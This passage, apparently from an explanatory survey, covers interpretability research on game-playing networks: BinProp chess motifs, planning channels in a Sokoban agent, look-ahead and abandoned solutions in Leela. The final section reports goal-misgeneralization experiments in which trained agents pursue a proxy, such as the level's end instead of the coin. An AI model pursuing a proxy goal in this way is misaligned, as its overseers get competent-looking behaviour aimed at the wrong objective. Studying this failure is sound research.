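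These scores are still low. Flipping a coin for each board would average about 0.35, since it would be right about half the time in each group and the worst of the three groups would usually fall somewhat below half. Real motifs can do worse than a coin because boards from the same position resemble one another, so a motif that is wrong about one board in a group is often wrong about nearly all of them. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute scores. Sets of motifs with higher scores also agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better (correlation 0.66).

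Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

BinProp depends on ideas a language model can put into code. Most of its motifs are familiar, such as a material lead or a pair of bishops, but a few motifs have no name in chess. One counts material only on the central squares from c3 to f6 and requires a lead of two points there. Another compares the two sides by the share of their legal moves that risk losing the moving piece. Anyone can check whether a board has these properties, but Press and Golubev say their score doesn't test whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning.

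### What it takes to understand a nameless concept

The concepts discovered in AlphaZero are nearly the opposite of these motifs. They come from the network's activations, but nobody can put them into words. Teaching can still test whether someone understands them. If a person studies a few examples and then handles new ones better, they have learned something from the examples.

A failure to teach a concept is harder to interpret than a success. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero, whose play has influenced human intuition, with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures extremely well but hasn't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. A system can therefore contain useful knowledge that people can't absorb, at least from its outputs alone. The teachability filter would discard such knowledge, so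 some of the 97.6% of candidates it removed may have been real concepts that this student couldn't learn.

The grandmasters' test also measured how well they could predict AlphaZero, because the correct answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's move. A person who has learned a concept should be able to anticipate the plans it leads to. A player's results would show that they had learned a particular concept only if they improved on its puzzles and not on equally difficult puzzles for other concepts. Four puzzles per concept in each phase are too few to show such a difference.

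As with probes, only an intervention can show that AlphaZero itself uses the vector, because the examples might share a second property that the student picks up. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the AlphaZero study, amplifies a concept vector in the network's activations, but it filtered the grandmasters' concepts only for teachability and novelty. Even if a concept has no name, researchers can use its prototypes to predict what an intervention should do. If AlphaZero uses the vector, deleting it should make AlphaZero miss the concept's plan in the prototype positions but play as well as before in other positions of the same difficulty.

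## A planning algorithm recovered from a puzzle-solving agent

Researchers have taken interventions further in a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can read planned moves from its activations, insert a different plan and see the agent carry it out. They have also traced much of the computation that produces the plan.

### Why a network without a planner seemed to plan

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

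Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on 900,000 such levels. Its network has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The layers are convolutional, so they compute each new number from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every square. The network keeps its channels in memory between moves. Before each move it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network has no search tree and isn't given the rules of the game, so it has to learn what a push does.

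The reward was 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one and −0.01 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps. Positive reward is rare, although the reward isn't strictly sparse because every step has a nonzero reward. A 30-step solution that never moves a box off its target earns 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7, and all of the positive reward comes from four pushes. The intermediate rewards for single boxes can encourage bad moves, because pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 immediately even if it blocks the way to the other boxes.

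After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with built-in structure for planning solved 56% to 84%. Its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. Most suggestively, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start. An agent with only fixed responses would gain nothing from waiting. But Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so their results didn't rule out a collection of learned rules of thumb that only looks like planning.

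### Reading future moves from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained an agent of the same design and probed it for two concepts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never.

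The correct values depend on the rest of the episode, so a probe has to predict what happens later. Bush and colleagues gave it only one layer's 32 activations $g_{x,y}$ for the square being probed. The probe computes a score $w_k^\top g_{x,y}$ for each value $k$ and picks the value with the highest score, using only 160 weights.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure because the agent never touches most squares. If 80% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is right 80% of the time. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score, which averages over the five values. It is high only if the probe finds most squares with each value and seldom assigns that value wrongly. In the 80% example, the probe that always predicts "never" would score 0.18 out of 1.

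Probes fitted to the network's activations did far better than probes fitted to the raw board. Adding the surrounding three-by-three patch as input barely helped the activation probes, although it helped the raw-board probes a lot. The network therefore stores its predictions about each square mostly at the matching position in its grid of activations.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the probing on difficult levels after retraining the agent with a larger penalty of 0.1 per step. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and their probe for the agent's own movements had a score of 72.3%. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. These figures exclude the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming and predictions are less reliable. A mistake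 in those early steps can make the level unsolvable.

### Plans that improve with time

When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the plan read by the probes became steadily more accurate. The plans, drawn as arrows on the board, grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the two parts met. Some plans also changed. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box, but within a few ticks the plan changed to a longer route. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, but these are selected examples, mostly from levels that they designed for the purpose.

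A more systematic test uses corridors. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. If the plan grows backwards from the far end, the agent should need more time to avoid this mistake in longer corridors. As predicted, to solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

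The retrained agent also sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matched times outside cycles, and it then rose faster than usual. Making the agent wait six steps before it could move removed about 75% of the early cycles. New versions of the agent, trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, replaced some of the circling with waiting, and the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Most of the circling therefore seems to help the agent plan, though some may be accidental.

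### Making the agent follow an inserted plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction $w_k$ to the activations for the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to those for the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

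| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions often succeeded too, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the long one more attractive. The probe directions did much better, especially in the last layer.

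Inserted plans can also replace thinking time. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting but most after waiting a few steps. Adding a single arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the backward plan had already arrived there, allowed it to solve many of them without waiting. Bush and colleagues also found that, across the first 50 million training steps, versions of the agent with more readable plans gained more from waiting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the inserted arrow that the plans explain the benefit of thinking time, since plan readability and the gain from waiting could both increase as the agent gets better at the game.

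Single changes on ordinary difficult levels had weaker effects. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the square where the box or the agent currently stood, using the smallest change that raised the probe's score for a new direction to a chosen level. For boxes, the agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. It often did not make pushes that would jam a box against a wall. Counting a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without such a jam raised the figure to 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

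The success rates above 90% in the hand-built levels, which seem to conflict with this result, came from interventions that also marked the whole short path as "never". Bush and colleagues found that without this step, interventions on the agent's path worked much less well. The agent's movements probably follow largely from the plan for the boxes, so changing one arrow under the agent doesn't change the reason for its movement.

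### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels of the retrained agent contain its plan, so it can be read without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. Another eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and eight hold the next action. They couldn't label the other 21.

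Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so two plans can use the same square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed. The network then uses the plan for the boxes to form the plan for the agent. A channel for the agent's downward moves copies the downward box plan one square higher, where the agent must stand to push. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current position and spread it over the whole grid, where the output layers read it.

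The researchers tested the labels by erasing what channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

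They also changed channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% using probes, so working with single channels gave a large improvement only for the agent's movements. Changing the channels for the next action worked about 99% of the time, but those channels sit just before the output and reveal little about planning.

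### How the kernels build a route

Because the plan is in single channels, the weights between those channels show how the network extends it. For the "box right" channel $r$, at position $x$ along a row, a simplified update is

$$r_x^{\text{new}} = f\big(a\,r_x + b\,r_{x-1} + c\,r_{x+1} + \text{other inputs}\big)$$

Here $f$ limits the size of the result. The weight $b$ extends a route forwards, because a box that moves right from one square arrives at the next and may continue. The weight $c$ extends a route backwards, because a box that has to move right from a square may have come from the square on its left. Other kernels allow turns by connecting channels for different directions. Their weights are smaller, so routes continue straight where possible.

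Suppose a box is in the top-left square of a three-by-three block, and the target is in the bottom-right square. The middle square is a wall, and the agent can walk all around the block. The box can go right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a level with two equally good routes like these. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

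At tick 1, the network detects the box and puts 0.4 into the "right" and "down" channels at its square. It also detects the target and puts 0.4 into "right" at the square to its left and into "down" at the square above it. At tick 2, with $b = c = 0.5$, the forward kernels add 0.2 to "right" in the top-middle square and to "down" in the middle-left square. The backward kernels add 0.2 to "right" in the bottom-left corner and to "down" in the top-right corner. Both routes now connect the box to the target.

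The box can't take both, so the two directions suppress each other at its square. Let the new "down" value be twice the old one minus "right", and the new "right" value be 1.8 times the old one minus "down". The small difference in weights breaks the tie. (This leaves out contributions from neighbouring squares.)

| Tick | "Down" at the box | "Right" at the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
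| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.78 | −0.16 |

From tick 5, the forward kernel passes half of the negative value to the top-middle square, and the losing route starts to disappear, beginning at the box end. The real network also settled on "down" at the box's square, four ticks after both routes had appeared.

The network handles dead ends similarly. If the top-right square is a wall, the network puts a negative number there in the "right" channel, say −1. The backward kernel carries −0.5 to the top-middle square, where the earlier 0.2 becomes −0.3. One tick later, −0.15 reaches the box's square, and the network now favors "down". The kernels that build a route therefore also remove it, without a separate procedure for backtracking.

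### Testing the algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account by changing the network. When they deleted the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In a larger level, a route growing from the target ran into a wall, faded and gave way to a correct one. When they made the negative values at that wall positive, the network kept a route through the wall.

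Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this last change in 512 levels, wherever a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from rules that avoid jammed boxes. That is plausible, but the test still clearly confirms the pruning mechanism only for moves further ahead.

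The researchers also used this account to make predictions about unfamiliar boards. The original output layers accept only a ten-by-ten board, so they replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action. The agent could then solve zigzag mazes up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, because the plan faded as it spread. If weak kernels caused the fading, strengthening them should help. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

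Another prediction was that the network might choose between routes without comparing their lengths. The kernels spread a plan a limited distance per tick, so a short route normally connects first and suppresses the longer one. To check this, the researchers started the network with two routes of 7 and 13 squares, each missing its last two squares. It chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Every step reduces the reward, but the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't appear to include that penalty. The network favors short routes because of how its plans grow, and this preference fails when a longer route has a head start.

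### What remains unexplained

The account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another partway through a plan. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which plan the agent chooses, and the researchers couldn't identify why. The labels also describe the channels only partially. A linear formula based on the current board and future moves gave values that correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box channels, 0.48 for combined channels, and 0.40 for unlabeled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds, since a linear formula can't capture how a plan develops or which routes the network rejects.

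The studies also disagree about whether the computation counts as search. Bush and colleagues call it a form of search that runs from boxes and targets in parallel. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search, because they found no value attached to each competing plan, and the benefit from thinking time didn't correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues did find competing routes, and suggested that the strength of the path channels acts somewhat like a value. The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. The network builds alternatives and selects one by comparing how strongly they are active, which is only a rough substitute for the reward they would bring.

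### Why this network was readable

The network has 1.29 million weights, about one eighty-fifth as many as the Leela network. Its small size made it possible to inspect every channel by hand, but other properties probably helped more. The activations for each square are at or near the same position in the network's grid, so a researcher can view a channel as an overlay on the board. The network applies the same kernels at every position, so an explanation of one three-by-three table of weights covers the whole board. The activations also have a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream of a transformer, which makes single units easier to interpret.

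Sokoban also made the work easier. Its moves are local and deterministic, and a plan is little more than a list of box pushes, so researchers could write down the right concepts before they looked inside the network. They could then check predicted pushes against what happened and build levels to distinguish between two explanations. They also knew that searching from both ends suits a puzzle with a clear start and goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and most of these networks also had the competition between directions. This suggests that the algorithm is a stable result of training this design on Sokoban.

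Larger agents lack several of these advantages. Leela's network keeps activations for each chess square, but its layers can connect distant squares directly, and a chess plan has to allow for an opponent's replies. Language models have no board to map their activations onto, and nobody can list in advance all the concepts their plans might use. Networks with other designs may also learn a different algorithm in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network without memory between moves, but nobody in these studies traced its algorithm through the weights.

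The Sokoban agent's designers gave its memory a grid layout, which made the agent interpretable and seems to have made it more capable too. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat list of units, the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99%, and a simpler network with flat memory did not improve with extra computation time. A larger agent without such a layout may therefore be harder to interpret partly because it has learned a different way to choose its moves.

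## How a self-taught chess network chooses its move

Several groups have found parts of a planning algorithm in Leela, but nobody has yet traced a complete one through the weights of a chess network, as researchers did for the Sokoban agent. These groups have also found thousands of positions in which those parts work much as usual but the network still plays the wrong move.

Most of this work concerns the 15-layer Leela network without the tree search that normally surrounds it. The network keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Squares exchange information through attention heads, and each layer has 24 of them. A head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every pair of squares, and square $i$ receives

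$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij} = 1$$

where $v_j$ is a short summary of the activations at square $j$. A researcher can cut the link from square $j$ to square $i$ by setting $A_{ij}$ to zero.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain that this network learned to imitate searches by an earlier Leela model rather than its own, so it is only indirectly self-taught. People also built in some knowledge of how pieces move by marking, in the input for each square, every square that some piece could reach from it in one move.

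### Three tests for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead in puzzles where the network was most likely to need it. They started with 900,000 Lichess chess puzzles, each with a single winning line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve those, and every puzzle that the main network got wrong, since they wouldn't know which line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

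This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The results are also stronger in these puzzles, so they may not apply to ordinary positions.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The researchers made a small change to the board that affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the main network on the original board and swapped in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, the swap's effect was largest at the altered square. In middle layers it was largest at h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and in late layers at g6, where the knight moves first.

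The same pattern held across the puzzles. At layer 10, swapping the activations on the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two targets, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

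Researchers examined single attention heads to find out how this information reaches the first move. Head 12 in layer 12 often links the third move's target square to the first move's. Cutting that link, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting all 4,095 other links in the same head had a much smaller effect.

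Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what the rook attacks from there. Blocking the information that leaves h4 through these heads should then make the network worse at choosing the first move. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, blocking the corresponding information lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, had little effect. Such heads are not very surprising, since the input already describes how pieces move.

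The remaining test used a probe that compares pairs of squares. Given the first move's target $t_1$, it estimates the third move's target as

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\big)$$

where $h_y$ is the activation vector of square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, against 15% for a network with random weights. It would probably do worse in ordinary play, because the researchers had chosen positions with one clear line that the network gets right.

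### Longer and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines. Probes could still identify the target square of the fifth move and, with low accuracy, that of the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. The patterns that link the first move to the third also link the third to the fifth and the fifth to the seventh, so the network seems to reuse the same mechanism.

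This mechanism is quite specialised. Head 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, particularly when checkmate is near. Another head in the same layer matters more in longer lines without a checkmate. No single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the third move recaptures on the square the opponent just moved to, or where all three moves land on different squares.

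Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time, but Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Altering the activations on the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the network compares the two continuations, which is closer to search than following one line. But Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

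### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They used the logit lens, a method from research on language models that feeds the activations of a middle layer to the network's output stage. This is simple in most modern transformers, where each layer only adds to a running sum. Leela also rescales the sum after each addition:

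$$h' = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha h + \text{Att}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha h' + \text{FF}(h')\big)$$

Here Att is the layer's attention part, FF is its feed-forward part, which processes each square separately, and $\alpha$ is a constant. To read layer $k$, the researchers set Att and FF to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. Some other versions of the lens are trained to match the final output. The researchers didn't do this because it would have hidden the disagreements they wanted to study.

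They then had the layers play a tournament against one another, with each layer always choosing its top move.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the last three layers. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves is only weakly related to the final ranking, although the middle layers are about as certain as the full network. The network therefore replaces one ranking with another rather than sharpening a vague version of its final answer. The middle layers are also weak players, so when one of them ranks the right move first, it may be for a poor reason.

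### A checkmate found and lost

In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next turn. The table shows the probability of this move and three others at several depths.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 (correct) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
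| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The correct move already ranks first after layer 0, but probably not because of look-ahead. The network at that point gives 98% of its probability to the queen's four captures, three of which lose. The change at layer 12 looks more like calculation, because the probability of the correct capture rises sharply while that of the losing capture on h2 falls sharply. The last two layers then reverse the choice, and the network retreats its queen to c8.

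The network's value output distinguishes the correct move from the mistake only after the move is played. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen captures on f1 and 0.3% after the queen retreats to c8. In the original position it gives Black only 1.4%, so it does not reflect the checkmate either. Cutting the look-ahead link in head 12 lowers the final probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead information still affects the output, but something else outweighs it.

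### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network solves it at a middle layer but not at its output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They included a puzzle only if the network assigns a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves when given the position in which that move is played. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the network's choice.

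In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and nearly half of the correct lines end in checkmate. The correct move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of these puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

The network also looks ahead in many forgotten puzzles, in much the same way as in solved ones, although the evidence is a little weaker. The researchers repeated all three earlier tests on these puzzles because the middle layers might have found the move without look-ahead, only through a bias toward checks and captures. Swapping activations gave the same pattern across squares and layers, with somewhat smaller effects. The link in head 12 again had an effect of more than 1.5 in log odds in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

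The link in head 12 isn't responsible for every correct answer in the middle layers. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which swapping activations showed look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the others, the information may have travelled by another path, or a bias toward captures may have been enough to keep the move in first place.

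In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention sublayer, so only the final feed-forward sublayer can displace it.

### Steering against safe play

Because the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play (safe in the chess sense). To measure it, they took terms from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety, and calculated how much each layer's choices would change them on average:

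$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, $c$ is the Stockfish term, $s$ is the position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a retreat adds 20 points of king safety and a sacrifice subtracts 60. A layer that gives each move 50% scores −20, and a layer that gives the retreat 90% and the sacrifice 10% scores +12. Leela's late layers put more weight than its earlier layers on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

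To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers changed the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The vector $g$ is the direction that most increases the network's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary positions. The number $\bar n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference. The best result came from weakening the network's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$, after which it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

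The researchers had chosen that setting on a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Random directions helped much less. However, with the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in this set that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so part of the gain must come from bolder play, which puzzles tend to reward. The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't show that 71.7% of them are calculated solutions that caution suppressed. Sandmann and colleagues also haven't found the mechanism that implements the preference.

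These mistakes don't follow from the training objective. The researchers ran Leela's self-play search, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network would have learned to imitate. On average, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits. Such positions probably never came up in training, where caution usually helps, and the network applied its cautious habit, learned without human examples, to positions where caution doesn't help.

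With enough search, the full Leela engine corrects the mistake, but the correct move takes more search to find because its starting probability is low. The last layer also helps the search in puzzles that the network solves, so removing the layer would not be a good fix.

These results show that knowing an algorithm inside a network only partly helps a researcher predict what the network will do. Someone who had tested Leela's look-ahead as carefully as Jenner and colleagues did would have had good reason to expect the winning move in many of these positions. To predict the actual move, they would also need to know what else affects the output and how strongly. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of various sizes, but they tested the causes in only one network.

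### Tracing one decision through the whole network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to map everything that contributes to a move. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network that also has 15 layers, which they describe as produced by the same kind of self-play and search as AlphaZero. Without search, BT4 finds 99.6% of mates-in-one and 70.7% of mates-in-five.

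A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features. Lin and colleagues used a related tool, the transcoder, which instead imitates what a feed-forward part does. From the part's input $x$, it calculates

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

where Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and $\hat y$ approximates the part's output. They built a similar imitation of each attention part, with features that each carry a single number between squares. Each imitation has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

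To explain a move, the method deletes active features one at a time from the real network and records the change in the move's probability. It keeps the most influential features and links two of them if deleting the earlier one changes the later one enough. Lin and colleagues call the resulting circuit of features a reasoning pathway.

The researchers don't report how much of the whole network's computation these circuits explain. Each imitation on its own accounts for more than 60% of the variance in the output of the part it copies, but errors could build up across 30 such parts. They trained the imitations on positions from human games, so they may have missed features that matter mainly in self-play. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently features responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and single units of the network 2.05.

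The circuits support the earlier evidence for look-ahead. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, rook-attack features were active on h4, and a feature in the last layer carried information from there back to g6. Circuits for different moves are also mostly separate. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves had about 13 in common, or 7.05% of the combined set. The network apparently evaluates several moves in parallel, as Cruz's experiments had suggested.

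Lin and colleagues' main example is one of the rare checkmates in one that BT4 misses. White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. The network assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, but it assigns 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. They found features that carry the bishop's support from d3 to h7. Cutting those links lowered the probability of the checkmate only to 23.4%, possibly because similar features in other layers have the same function.

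Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends, and it is correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the network's probability of playing the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The network therefore represents both the bishop's support and the lack of a defender, the two facts that make the capture checkmate, and both affect its choice. From these features alone, one would expect the network to play the move.

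A white pawn on g2 makes the network less likely to choose the checkmate, even though the pawn only protects the queen and has no bearing on the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%, and deleting the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position look secure and so biases the network towards a more conservative move. Their tests of the intermediate steps are less convincing. For example, weakening a feature that responds to whether the queen is protected raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn clearly changes the decision, but how it does so is still mostly unexplained.

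## What a policy pursues, and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations

A policy can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them to reach the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels at random, so that two goals coincided throughout training, and then tested the agents in levels where the goals no longer coincided. As with the coin in the corner of the grid, the reward during training was the same whichever goal an agent pursued.

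### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, where the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

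It is hard to measure how strongly an agent pursues the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often touches it on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that this small difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

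They ran three other experiments of the same kind.

| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent goes to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Agent goes to the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

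In the last game, opening a chest uses up a key and earns the reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them only delayed the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because they are a less sparse signal than opened chests.

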